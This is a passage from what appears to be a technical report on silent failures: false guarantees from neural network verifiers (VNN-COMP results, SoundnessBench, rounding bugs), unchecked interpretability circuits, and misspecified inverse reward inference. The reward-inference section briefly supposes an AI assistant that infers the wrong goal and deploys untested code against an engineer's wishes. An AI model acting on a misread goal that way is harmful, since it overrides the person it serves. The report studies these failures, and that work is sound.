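| Exact radius (31) | The box ends just before the nearest counterexample | 19 | 19 | 27 | 19 | 24 |
| Input corners (22) | Rival scores are convex, so they peak at a corner of the box, where they are still too low | 19 | 12 | 19 | 19 | – |
| Paired biases (46) | The correct score is a positive constant plus terms that are never negative | 36 | 34 | 35 | 36 | 31 |
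| Constant on the box (5) | The first layers map the whole box to one point | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | – |
| Contraction (50) | Each layer shrinks the differences between inputs | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Dominant-key attention (18) | One token keeps most of the attention weight | 18 | – | 18 | – | – |
| Fixed-order attention (17) | The attention output cannot move far enough | 17 | – | 17 | 17 | – |
| Polynomial network (22) | The box does not touch the boundary between classes | 16 | – | 11 | 0 | – |

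Difficulty depends on the verifier as well as the instance. PyRAT proved all 14 exclusive-pair networks, taking 21 seconds on average, while Marabou proved only two. NeuralSAT, which uses SAT-style clause learning about which units are on or off, did best on the exact-radius instances but proved fewer than half of the exclusive pairs. Using the best verifier for each construction would have proved at least 202 instances, compared with 193 for α,β-CROWN alone. All five verifiers proved every contraction network, including some with ten contracting layers, so depth alone does not make a network hard.

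The known answers are less certain for two groups of constructions, which make up 53 of the 225 instances. For the polynomial networks, the researchers searched for a point where the box meets the boundary, starting from 50 random places, and kept the instances where they found none. This is good evidence that no such point exists, but not proof. The exact-radius answers depend on an integer-programming solver that works with rounded numbers.

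### The Difficulty Profile

Troxell and colleagues also propose five measures of an instance's difficulty, which they call its Difficulty Profile. All five can be computed without running a verifier. The measures use a sample of inputs x₁, x₂, … from the box, and η is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

- **Smallest sampled margin:** M = min μ(xᵢ). A small value suggests that a counterexample is close.
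- **Relative interval gap:** G = (M − L)/(|M| + η), where L is the lower bound on the margin from interval bounds. A large value means that the bounds are loose.
- **Unstable fraction:** U = unstable units/all units, for a ReLU network.
- **Local-region complexity:** A = the logarithm of the number of distinct gradients in the sample, after scaling and rounding. The gradient lists how fast the margin changes with each input coordinate.
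- **Effective dimension:** d = the average of (Σ|gⱼ|)²/(Σgⱼ² + η), where the gⱼ are the entries of the gradient. If r coordinates matter equally and the rest not at all, d is r.

For the two-unit network above, M is 0.2 and L is −0.3, so G is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. Both units are unstable, so U is 1. The margin is flat, then rises, then is flat again, which gives three pieces but only two distinct gradients, so A is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The margin changes on only a quarter of the range, so evenly spread samples give d ≈ 0.25.

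The researchers compared these measures with timeouts on their own instances and on two older benchmarks of trained networks, MNIST_fc and oval21. The clearest cases involve the interval gap and the effective dimension. In MNIST_fc, the last 16 of the 90 instances have interval gaps of at least 200,000, several orders of magnitude above the others, which suggests that loose bounds are the main obstacle there. In oval21, at most two verifiers could prove each of seven consecutive instances, and all seven have an effective dimension above 1,000, more than twice the highest value in MNIST_fc.

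The unstable fraction separates timeouts from solved cases less consistently, and it had little effect on the timeout rate when the effective dimension was small. A network can also be hard to verify without high region complexity. In the input-corner networks, A is zero and d is close to zero, but verifiers slowed down or timed out as the interval gap grew. As with SAT, no single measure is enough to predict difficulty.

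It is uncertain how well a combination of the five measures would work on new networks. Troxell and colleagues list 22 others they tried and dropped, often because they correlated poorly with running times or timeouts. Choosing measures this way tends to make the ones kept look better on the data used to choose them than on new data. They dropped parameter count because it doesn't distinguish large networks that are easy to verify from small ones that are hard.

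### Wrong verdicts

All 225 instances were robust, but Marabou reported five as non-robust, NeuralSAT two and nnenum one. Troxell and colleagues attribute many of these errors to numerical tolerance, the small rounding error a program accepts when checking a condition. For example, several verifiers reported nonexistent counterexamples when ε was 0.999 times the exact radius. A user can often expose such errors by running the network on the reported counterexample.

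The researchers found a more dangerous error when they set ε above the exact radius, where the networks were not robust. To prove robustness, a verifier has to rule out a counterexample for every rival class. A preliminary routine in one popular open-source verifier checked the rivals in turn but returned only the result for the last one. If the second of nine rivals could overtake the correct class and the ninth could not, the verifier could falsely report that the network was robust. The developers have since corrected the bug.

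The 225 robust instances could never have revealed this bug, because no rival class can win on any of them and the last result is therefore always correct. A test set needs non-robust instances as well. The Difficulty Profile would not have helped either, since the error depended on the order of the classes, not on how hard the instance was. Quick answers are no safer than slow ones. In another set of tests, *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) found that almost all wrong verdicts came within the first few seconds of a 900-second limit.

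### Difficulty near the exact radius

By definition, the right answer changes at the exact radius, but it takes experiments to tell whether solving time also rises sharply there, as it does near the satisfiability threshold. Troxell and colleagues offer some evidence from polynomial networks. They placed x₀ 0.02 from a known point on the boundary between classes and ran α,β-CROWN with boxes that reached 75%, 95% and 99.5% of the way to that point. It proved all five instances at 75%, four of five at 95% and one of five at 99.5%. The successful runs averaged about seven or eight seconds at all three distances, and the others timed out at 300 seconds.

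Five instances per distance are far too few to establish that the change is as sharp as it looks. A second set of runs shows that a similar jump could easily have another cause. With the box at 75% of the distance, α,β-CROWN proved every network whose polynomial had an even degree, up to 22, and timed out on all four with an odd degree (17, 19, 19 and 21). Unlike even powers, odd powers are not convex, so these timeouts may have more to do with how the verifier bounds odd powers than with general difficulty.

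Counterexamples also become harder to find near the exact radius. Tjeng and colleagues compared their exact verifier with a standard attack that searches for counterexamples by following the gradient. At the largest radius they tested, the attack found counterexamples for 39% of test images, but the verifier showed that 49% had one. The attack was far more likely to miss when the nearest counterexample was close to the edge of the box. Someone who takes a failed attack as proof of robustness would be wrong most often in these cases.

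Together, these results suggest that both proofs and counterexamples are harder to find near the exact radius. They don't show that the hard range narrows as networks grow, as it would in a sharp transition like the one in random SAT.

A user can at least measure how wide the undecided range is for one input. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes a procedure that queries a verifier at many radii and returns lower and upper bounds on the exact radius. Queries can time out, and if the time budget runs out, the gap between the bounds is the range left undecided.

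### Predicting timeouts during a run

In *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*, Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025) applied running-time prediction to neural network verifiers, to their knowledge for the first time. This could save a lot of computation. On one benchmark, α,β-CROWN used 52 GPU-hours and solved only 193 of 500 instances.

At regular intervals, a classifier estimates whether the run will miss its time limit. Some of its features are available before the first split, including the margin at x₀, the lower bound from a quick method, the smallest margin that an attack could reach, and the number of unstable units. Others track the search, such as the number of cases so far, the share already proved, and the current bounds on the margin. If the classifier's confidence that the run will time out exceeds a threshold that the user sets, the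 program stops the run and returns "unknown". A threshold of 0.5 saves the most time, while 0.99 stops only runs that look almost certain to fail.

Across several benchmarks and three verifiers, this cut total running time by 64% on average while solving about as many instances as before. Many timeouts can therefore be predicted well before the time limit, at least when the classifier was trained on similar instances. A wrong prediction turns a solvable instance into an "unknown", but never into a false guarantee.

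An "unknown" result can still mislead if it is later left out of the statistics. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) used α,β-CROWN with a limit of 45 seconds per query and excluded timeouts from its robustness figures. Only 1% to 5% of the instances in its main experiments timed out, so excluding them could not change those figures much. But on MNIST_fc, the most successful of Troxell and colleagues' five verifiers solved only 47 of 90 instances, and leaving out the other 43 could change the result greatly.

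### The scale that verifiers reach

Troxell and colleagues say that modern verifiers can scale to networks with millions of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The largest network in VNN-COMP 2025 was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The verifier α,β-CROWN decided all 18 VGG16 instances, but some allowed only a single pixel to change. When few inputs can vary, most units tend to be stable, so even a large network can be easy to verify.

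Transformers are much harder to verify. The competition included two small image transformers, with two and three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. Their designers had already removed the instances that a simple method could prove. α,β-CROWN, the most successful verifier, proved 125 of the remaining 200 instances, each within 100 seconds. The attention networks in VeriStress-GT, from 2026, take at most 32 tokens as input, and Troxell and colleagues leave verifiers for the components of modern language models to future work. OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, about two million times as many as the competition's transformers. Verifying a frontier model as a whole is far beyond any of these tools.

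Verifiers can handle a small network that works alongside a large one. The competition's safeNLP benchmark has two classifiers, each with about 4,000 parameters, that could screen messages to a chatbot. One recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which the classifier takes as input. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN decided all 1,080 instances within the 20-second limit for each, and found counterexamples in 647 of them.

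Each proof covers a box around the numbers for one sentence and a set of automatically generated variations, but does not cover the language model that produces the numbers. If a user's phrasing of the question falls outside the box, the classifier may miss it even though the proof is correct.

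## When do verifiers and interpretability tools report guarantees that are false?

Running the network on a false counterexample exposes the error, but a false guarantee comes with no input to test. Since most benchmarks have no known answers, a false guarantee goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a real counterexample.

An error in a verifier can go unnoticed, as happened in the 2023 edition of VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers. On a benchmark of small image transformers, the verifier Marabou reported that the property being checked held in every instance, and no participant found a counterexample to any of them. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that Marabou's result later turned out to be unsound because of problems in how it used an external solver.

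### What a wrong answer costs

The organisers of VNN-COMP try to discourage guessing. In 2025, a tool gained 10 points for a correct answer, lost 150 for a wrong one, and scored zero for a timeout or "unknown". When tools disagreed, the one that reported a violation had to supply a counterexample, which the organisers checked by running the network on it.

Suppose a verifier can't finish a proof but has good reason to think that the property holds. If its chance of being wrong is p, answering "holds" earns on average

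10 × (1 − p) − 150 × p = 10 − 160p.

The expected score is positive whenever p is below 1/16, or 6.25%. A tool that answers "holds" whenever it is 95% sure gains two points per answer on average, although one in 20 of these guarantees is false. Most people who deploy a network relying on a proof would want a much lower error rate.

The penalty is even weaker in practice, because a false "holds" loses points only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. Otherwise it earns 10 points. If the other tools expose one false guarantee in four, guessing raises a tool's expected score as long as fewer than 25% of its guesses are wrong. The organisers also score each benchmark separately and count a negative total as zero. In 2025, the verifier CORA gave 11 right answers and one wrong one on a benchmark with 12 instances. Its total of −40 was counted as zero, so a second wrong answer would not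 have lowered its score.

### Wrong answers in 2025 and 2026

Rounding can make the same network produce slightly different outputs on different machines, so Kaulen and colleagues scored the 2025 results twice. For the final ranking, a counterexample had to violate the property with no tolerance when the organisers reran it. The alternative scoring allowed a tolerance of one millionth. The table shows the wrong answers on the main set of benchmarks, including reported violations that lacked a valid counterexample, so not all of them are false guarantees. A dash means the tool did not enter.

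| Tool | 2025, no tolerance | 2025, small tolerance | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |
| Vibecheck | – | – | 0 |
| SuperSimple | – | – | 14 |
| ACT | – | – | 10 |
| Agate | – | – | 955 |

The tolerance raised the 2025 total from 62 to 495, mostly because of SobolBox. This tool samples inputs, searches for the highest and lowest outputs near the most promising ones, and reports "holds" if the range it found contains no violation. The true range may be wider, and these answers are high-confidence but unsound, according to the tool's own description.

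On safeNLP, the benchmark of small classifiers that could screen messages to a chatbot, SobolBox reported that 816 properties held. The organisers counted 403 of these answers (49%) as wrong with the tolerance and 21 (2.6%) without it. The error rate without the tolerance was below 1/16, so the guesses earned points overall.

The stricter rule also let contradictory answers both count as correct. On the 1,080 instances of safeNLP, the organisers credited α,β-CROWN with 647 counterexamples and SobolBox with 795 correct guarantees, so at least 362 instances were credited with both a counterexample and a guarantee. On a benchmark with 200 image-classification instances, NNV came first by reporting that the property held in 190, while α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 29. With the tolerance, 19 of NNV's answers became errors and it dropped to last place. NNV includes a method for large networks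 that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain these errors.

The organisers kept the same points in 2026 but changed how they check counterexamples, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The input must now lie exactly within the permitted range, and the organisers run every counterexample on the same fixed software. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample refutes every "holds" answer. If it does so only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found it gets full points and the tools that answered "holds" keep theirs, so opposite answers can both earn points.

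Agate's 955 errors are probably less serious than they look. According to its developer, a last-minute bug corrupted its counterexamples, and the organisers accepted none of them. Anyone who ran the network on these counterexamples would have noticed that they were invalid.

Vibecheck finished second with no recorded errors, although its developers had an AI coding tool, Claude Code, write it in two months. It reported that 1,947 properties held. This is good evidence that it rarely errs on benchmarks of this kind, but only where another tool could find a counterexample.

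### Planting counterexamples that attacks miss

SoundnessBench needs no second tool because it uses networks with planted counterexamples. Zhou and colleagues start with a random input x₀ and a label, and pick a random point x* near a corner of the box around x₀. They then train a network towards two conflicting goals, which are to misclassify x* and to correctly classify every input that an attack finds in the box.

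An ordinary training objective would keep raising the wrong class's score at x*, which tends to make the counterexample easier for attacks to find. Zhou and colleagues therefore stop rewarding further increases once the wrong class leads by 0.01. The second goal causes a different problem, because learning to resist a new attack often undoes the network's resistance to earlier ones. To prevent this, each round of training includes the attacks from the last 300 rounds.

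After training, Zhou and colleagues attack each network much harder, following the gradient for 5,000 steps from each of 1,000 starting points and adding a standard combination of other attacks. They discard every instance on which an attack succeeds. Of 260 planted counterexamples in 26 networks, 206 survived. In the two networks where they measured the distance from the planted counterexample x* to an input that the network classified correctly, it averaged only 0.0003 in a box of radius 0.5 and 0.0007 in a box of radius 0.2. The benchmark also includes 260 ordinary instances, so that developers can't assume every property is false.

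A sound verifier can find the counterexample or give up on these 206 instances, but it can never prove the property. Three established verifiers did report false proofs:

- **α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT** each gave up to 10 false guarantees on the 20 instances with average pooling, a layer that replaces groups of neighbouring values with their averages. The number depended on how the tool split the problem into cases.
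- **Marabou**, in its 2023 version, gave 19 false guarantees on 20 transformer instances and 10 on 18 instances with the tanh activation function.

PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou reported no false guarantees, although neither could process the transformers. A verifier that gives up on every instance would also pass this test, so passing is stronger evidence of soundness if the verifier also proves many of the ordinary instances.

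The pooling errors came from auto_LiRPA, a library that both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT use to compute bounds. An average-pooling layer slides a window across its input, and neighbouring windows overlap if the step is smaller than the window's width. The library computed bounds as if the step always equalled the width, so it returned unsound bounds without a warning when the two differed. Its developers have since fixed the bug.

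A user who ran both verifiers as a precaution would have seen them agree on a false guarantee. The competition's method for settling disputes has the same weakness, because it relies on at least one tool finding a counterexample. Agreement is better evidence when the tools share no code and use different methods. The developers suspected that Marabou's errors came from its interaction with Gurobi, an external optimisation program, but the exact cause remained unknown.

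VNN-COMP adopted a version of SoundnessBench in 2025, with 50 instances that all had counterexamples. α,β-CROWN, whose team had proposed the benchmark, found a counterexample for all 50. NeuralSAT reported that 12 of the properties held, and CORA reported that 18 did. Because of the strict rule for counterexamples, each of these 30 false guarantees earned 10 points in the final ranking, although the benchmark's description stated that every property was false. With the small tolerance, each lost 150 points instead. The organisers listed using known answers directly as an idea for future competitions, and listed it again in 2026.

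SoundnessBench complements VeriStress-GT, whose main set contains only robust networks and so can't expose a false proof of robustness. Neither benchmark can rule out bugs in layers or settings that it doesn't include. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, all the false guarantees came from networks with average pooling, tanh or transformer layers, and none from the 16 plainer networks, so a test set limited to plain networks would have missed them all.

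### Rounding and the code that runs

A bug-free verifier can still report a false guarantee, because most verifiers treat a network as a function of real numbers, while a computer rounds the result of almost every operation. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* illustrates the difference with SoftSign, an activation function that divides x by 1 + |x|. Over the real numbers, SoftSign never decreases as x increases. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, however, it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286.

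The decrease comes from rounding in the denominator. Adding 1 to 15 gives exactly 16, but adding 1 to the larger input gives a number halfway between two that the format can represent. The computer rounds it up, so the denominator is slightly too large and the result too small. Such errors are tiny, but a network performs many operations, and the order in which a program adds numbers also changes the result. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity showed in *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) that a verifier that is sound over the real numbers can still give false guarantees about a network running on deployed hardware.

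An apparent remedy is to verify the program that computes the network, including its rounding. General-purpose software verifiers already do this for C programs. The floating-point study tested eight of them on 912 small programs, ranging from single mathematical functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. The researchers knew the right answers in advance, for example because they had tried every possible 32-bit input to some functions of one variable.

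On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of the programs, a wrong one on 3%, and none on the other 86%. More than one in five of their verdicts was therefore wrong. Under VNN-COMP's rules, these results would score an average of −3.4 points per program. Results varied widely between tools, but none could reliably check more than one layer of a network at a time.

Nearly all the wrong verdicts came quickly, so a short running time did not indicate that a verdict was reliable. One suspected cause was poor support for C's standard mathematical functions, but the results hardly improved when the researchers gave the tools explicit code for these functions.

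Closeness to the true threshold didn't explain difficulty in this test either. The researchers trained networks to imitate a polynomial, measured the largest error over a small range of inputs, and asked the tools to prove that the error stayed below various limits. Limits far from the true maximum usually make such problems easier for neural network verifiers, but they didn't for these tools.

A tool's performance can also change between versions. An earlier edition of the benchmark led to large improvements in most of the tools between 2023 and 2024. But some newer versions of one verifier, ESBMC, did worse than older ones when the researchers tested versions going back to 2018. Someone who updates a verifier therefore needs to repeat the tests.

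Benchmarks for verifiers can contain errors. To turn logical formulas into networks with known answers, the researchers needed a condition that forces each input to be close to 0 or 1. They found that a condition in an earlier published proof is true of every number between 0 and 1, so it doesn't restrict the inputs. Networks built with it could have had counterexamples even when the formula had no solution, and the benchmark would have marked a verifier wrong for correctly finding one.

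### Circuit discovery

Researchers also use some interpretability tools to make claims about all the inputs in a range after testing only a few. In circuit discovery, for example, they look for the part of a network responsible for a behaviour. They typically switch off the other units, or replace their outputs with fixed values, and report the remaining units as the circuit if the behaviour persists on a sample of inputs.

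Suppose a network takes an input x between 0 and 1 and computes

ReLU(x) − 200 × ReLU(x − 0.99),

where a negative output means "block this request". The output is negative only when x is above about 0.995. Someone who tests 100 random inputs has a 60% chance of never seeing a negative output. Removing the second unit would then change no decision in the tests, so they would report the first unit as the whole circuit. But at x = 1 the network outputs −1 and the circuit outputs 1. A team that used this circuit to explain when the network blocks requests would miss the unit that does the blocking.

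Finding the smallest circuit is also hard in the worst case. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) analysed many versions of the problem for multi-layer perceptrons (plain networks of fully connected layers). One version is to decide whether any circuit of at most a given size produces the same output as the network on a given input. This is NP-complete, although checking a proposed circuit only requires running it once.

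Checking a circuit becomes hard if it has to match the network on every input, because this amounts to a network verification problem. Adolfi and colleagues proved that many versions of the circuit problem remain intractable even when particular features of the network or circuit are small. Several common kinds of approximation don't help either. These are worst-case results, so they don't show that the circuits researchers look for in trained networks are hard to find.

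Some weaker versions of the smallest-circuit problem are easy. Suppose a network has 1,000 units, and its output on one input changes when all of them are switched off. We can list the units in any order and use binary search to find a point where switching off one more unit changes the output, which takes about ten tests. The units still on just before that point form a circuit that contains at least one unit it needs, but it may also contain hundreds that it doesn't. Adolfi and colleagues call such circuits quasi-minimal. A researcher who reports exactly that is correct, but a reader who takes the circuit to be the smallest possible may be wrong.

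A verifier can check whether a circuit matches the network on every input in a range. It combines the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, then searches for an input where their outputs differ by more than an allowed amount. In the example above, it would find x = 1.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, from February 2026, compared circuits found by sampling with circuits checked by α,β-CROWN. On image networks, the checked circuits stayed faithful to the full network over continuous ranges of inputs considerably more often than the sampled ones. The results exclude the 1% to 5% of instances that timed out. This hardly affects a comparison between methods, but it matters to someone who needs a guarantee for each circuit.

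These checks are only as reliable as the verifier, so a bug like the one in auto_LiRPA could make a wrong circuit pass. The guarantee also depends on how the researchers replace the outputs of the removed units. A circuit that works when those outputs are set to zero may fail when they take values from another input.

### Which errors could difficulty predict?

The false guarantees in these tests come from implementation bugs, number formats, and heuristics whose answers are not checked. A model that predicts an instance's difficulty would help with each to a different degree.

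Difficulty is a poor guide to implementation bugs. The pooling bug depended on a layer's step and window width, so once developers knew about it, they could identify the affected networks from their descriptions without measuring difficulty. Difficulty may even hide a bug, because a faulty verifier gives a false guarantee only if it completes its proof. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, α,β-CROWN gave false guarantees on up to nine of nine instances for one pooling network with 25 inputs, but on none of ten for a similar network with 75 inputs. The larger problem may have been too hard for the verifier to complete a faulty proof, but two networks are too few to tell.

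Rounding errors are more predictable. They can reverse a verdict only when the margin comes very close to zero somewhere in the box, and such instances also tend to be hard to verify. A small margin at any sampled input is therefore a useful warning, but finding none proves little, since sampling can miss the worst point. It is safer to accept a proof only if the proven margin exceeds an upper bound on the rounding error for the hardware and software that will run the network.

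The risk that an unchecked heuristic reports a false guarantee depends on how likely its own search is to miss every counterexample. If counterexamples fill one millionth of a box, 10,000 random inputs will miss them all 99% of the time, even if another method could find one quickly. On safeNLP, α,β-CROWN decided every instance within the 20-second limit, but about half of SobolBox's guarantees were false. A model trained to predict α,β-CROWN's running time would have rated these instances as easy. To predict SobolBox's errors, researchers would need to train a model on cases where SobolBox missed a counterexample that another tool found.

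## When does reward inference return a wrong answer that looks right?

A wrong reward function may fit everything the person has done so far. This makes it harder to refute than a verifier's false guarantee, which one counterexample can refute.

The standard formulation of reward inference is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy that collects the most reward under a given reward function, whereas IRL looks for a reward function that explains observed actions. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) distinguishes two uses. The first is imitation. An engineer who wants a robot to copy a good driver can use any inferred reward that leads to good driving, even if it doesn't match the driver's motives. The second is learning a person's actual preferences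 so that an AI system can act on them. This use is harder, and it is the one that matters for alignment. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), for example, proposes learning a reward function from a user's feedback and then training an agent to maximise it.

### One planning problem per candidate

In the Bayesian form of IRL, a reward function R becomes more probable the better it explains the actions a₁, a₂, … that the person took in the situations s₁, s₂, …:

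P(R | actions) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × …

P(R) is the prior, the probability of R before any observations. The other factors need a model of how people act on their preferences. A common choice is Boltzmann rationality:

P(a | s, R) = exp(β × Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β × Q(s, b)),

where the sum runs over all available actions b. Q(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect under R after taking action a and acting optimally from then on. The constant β sets how reliably the person picks the better action. At β = 0 they choose at random.

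Computing Q takes the most computation, because "acting optimally from then on" is a planning problem, and each candidate reward has its own. *Toward Computationally Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Reward Shaping* (Cooke, Klyne et al., 2023) describes typical IRL algorithms as loops that find an optimal policy at every step. A program that tries 10,000 candidate rewards therefore solves 10,000 planning problems, and planning is intractable in the worst case. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) points out that the set of possible goals may be infinite, in which case the program can't list all the candidates.

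Reward inference can return a wrong reward because the behaviour fits several rewards, because the model of the person is wrong, or because the computation stopped too early. Only stopping early is strictly a solver failure, and it is the only one of the three that more computation can fix.

### Behaviour that fits several rewards

Suppose an AI assistant observes an engineer who always tests code before deploying it, at a company whose deployment system rejects untested code. The engineer may care about testing, or may care only about deploying and test because the system requires it. Either reward fully explains everything the assistant has observed. If the company later drops the requirement, an assistant that inferred the wrong reward will either deploy untested code against the engineer's wishes or waste time on tests the engineer doesn't want.

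Ng and Russell described exactly which rewards fit a given policy. Let R list the reward for each state, and let γ be the discount factor, so that a reward t steps away counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one. P_π is the table of probabilities of moving between states under the person's policy, and P_a is the same table for always taking action a. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

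(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0,

where I is the identity matrix. The term (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward from each state under the person's policy, so the condition means that switching to another action for one step never helps. These are linear constraints, which a computer can handle quickly, but they usually leave infinitely many rewards. One of them is always the zero reward, under which every policy is equally good.

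*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) separates the harmless part of this ambiguity from the rest. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same choices in every environment as rewards of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, since only the units and the starting point differ. The engineer's two possible rewards lead to different choices in some environments, so observing the engineer in one of those can tell them apart. Amin and Singh proved that a learner who can freely choose how actions lead to new states needs only a small, logarithmic number of environments to identify any non-constant reward, up to units and starting point. Observing the engineer in one system that accepts untested code would be enough. Such an experiment is much harder to arrange when the question is how someone would want an AI system to act in a disaster.

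When the learner can't choose the environment, some of the ambiguity about the reward is permanent. Skalse and Abate note that giving any value to the reward for an event that never happens doesn't change which policies are better. Untested code never goes live under the company's current rules, so observations under those rules can't show how the engineer feels about it. Under any of the standard models, an inferred reward may lead to the wrong policy once the rules of the environment change, even if the model of the person is perfect.

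A program that returns only one reward hides all this. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) warn that, depending on its objective or how it breaks ties, a solver may return a reward that can't separate the observed behaviour from worse behaviour. A new version of the solver could therefore return a different reward from the same data without either version reporting a problem.

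Returning the whole set of fitting rewards is more honest, but estimating that set takes a lot of data. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that in the worst case it takes on the order of

(H³ × S × A / ε²) × (log(1/δ) + S)

samples, for S states, A actions and tasks of H steps. Here ε is the permitted error, on a scale where rewards lie between −1 and 1, and δ is the permitted chance of exceeding it. With 100 states, 10 actions, 20 steps, an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, this comes to about 80 billion samples, up to a constant factor. The bound holds even if the learner can ask what the expert would do in any state. Metelli and colleagues also showed that simply sampling every state and action equally often comes close to it.

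### A wrong model of the person

Suppose someone would rather eat fruit than sweets but picks sweets 70% of the time out of habit. A program assumes that people choose what they prefer 70% of the time. After ten choices, seven of them sweets, it calculates odds of 30 to 1 that the person prefers sweets. After 50 choices in the same proportion, the odds are about 23 million to 1. The calculation is exact, but more data increases the odds it assigns to the wrong answer.

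Skalse and Abate worked out which mistakes about the person each of the three standard models can tolerate. The answer depends on whether the inferred reward needs only to identify the right policy or must also rank all policies correctly.

| Model of the person | Mistakes tolerated if only the best policy matters | Mistakes tolerated if the full ranking matters |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal: always picks a best action | None | Can't recover the ranking even when the model is right |
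| Boltzmann-rational: picks better actions more often | Any, if the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | Only a wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy: trades reward against keeping choices random | Some, but they have no simple description | Only a wrong weight on randomness |

The person who eats sweets out of habit violates the condition in the second row, because the best action isn't the most frequent one.

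None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor. Say a contractor takes a job worth 10 now over one a year later. A program that assumes a discount factor of γ = 0.9 per year infers that the later job is worth at most 11.1 to the contractor. If the contractor's real discount factor is 0.5, the later job could be worth up to 20. Skalse and Abate found this sensitivity surprising because researchers often choose γ somewhat arbitrarily.

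A wrong model of the environment can reverse an inferred preference. Here is an example with simple numbers, similar to one from Metelli and colleagues. An expert can choose between two actions. The first leads to outcome X with probability 51% and otherwise to Y, and the second leads to each with probability 50%. The expert chooses the first, so they must like X at least as much as Y. If the program estimates the 51% as 49%, it infers the opposite. Even after 1,000 observations of the first action, the estimate would fall below 50% about a quarter of the time.

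Skalse and Abate's theorems require the inferred reward to have exactly the right best policy or ranking, so they don't show that a small mistake always does much harm. Their later review, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), cites experiments by Lawrence Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of the person led to large errors in the inferred reward, but better models reduced those errors. It also cites Rachel Freedman and colleagues, who found that a program can go catastrophically wrong if it is mistaken about which options the person had.

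A learner can still infer the wrong reward if it learns its model of the person from the same behaviour. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that a learner that prefers simple explanations will always have degenerate ones available. For example, it can explain any behaviour by assuming that the person is perfectly rational and wanted to do exactly what they did, or that they are perfectly irrational and wanted the opposite.

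Kim and colleagues avoid a detailed model by asking only for an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of optimal. Their method keeps the rewards that respect every limit, so adding demonstrators never enlarges the set. They also prove that two common alternatives, one based on maximum entropy and one on ranked demonstrations, can retain a fixed error on data from which their method recovers the right set almost exactly. However, the guarantee assumes that the limits are correct. If someone sets a limit of 1% for a demonstrator who falls 5% short of optimal, the method can discard the true reward and return the remaining ones without a warning.

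### A planner that stops too early

An assistant has to infer whether a technician leaving an office is going to the server room or the storeroom. The server room is five steps to the east, but the door just before it is locked. The only open route starts to the west, passes the storeroom after six steps, and reaches the server room after 14. The technician usually goes to the server room, so the prior is 80% for the server room and 20% for the storeroom.

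The technician takes three steps west. Each step has a reward of −1, and β is 1. Whichever room they want, a step west brings them one step closer along an open route and a step east takes them one step further away, so Q is 2 higher for a step west. Boltzmann rationality then gives a step west a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 88%, for both goals. Because the three steps are equally likely under either goal, the probability that the technician wants the server room stays at 80%.

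Now suppose that, to save time, the planner looks only three moves ahead and estimates the rest by straight-line distance. Its search never reaches the locked door, so it predicts that someone who wants the server room will walk east. The probability of each step west drops to 12% for that goal and stays the same for the storeroom.

| | Three steps west, if going to the server room | Three steps west, if going to the storeroom | Final probability of the storeroom |
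|---|---|---|---|
| Full planning | 0.68 | 0.68 | 20% |
| Three moves ahead | 0.0017 | 0.68 | 99% |

The program assigns 99% probability to the storeroom. Every planning call finished normally and the probabilities add up to one, so the user has no sign that anything went wrong. A user who checked the result by raising the depth from three moves to four would be reassured, because the planner still doesn't try the door and so returns exactly the same answer.

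In this example, the program could at least warn that its plans never reached either room. The warning wouldn't reveal the right answer, but the failure would no longer be silent.

Cooke and colleagues cite earlier methods that deliberately cut planning short to save computation. Whether that is a mistake depends on how the person plans. If the technician had forgotten about the locked door and planned only three steps ahead, the shallow planner would be the correct model and full planning would be misspecified.

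### A sampler that stays in one region

When there are too many rewards to list, programs often use a sampler. It starts from one candidate reward, repeatedly proposes a small change, and accepts or rejects the change based on how probable the new candidate is compared with the current one. In the long run, the share of time it spends on each group of rewards matches that group's probability.

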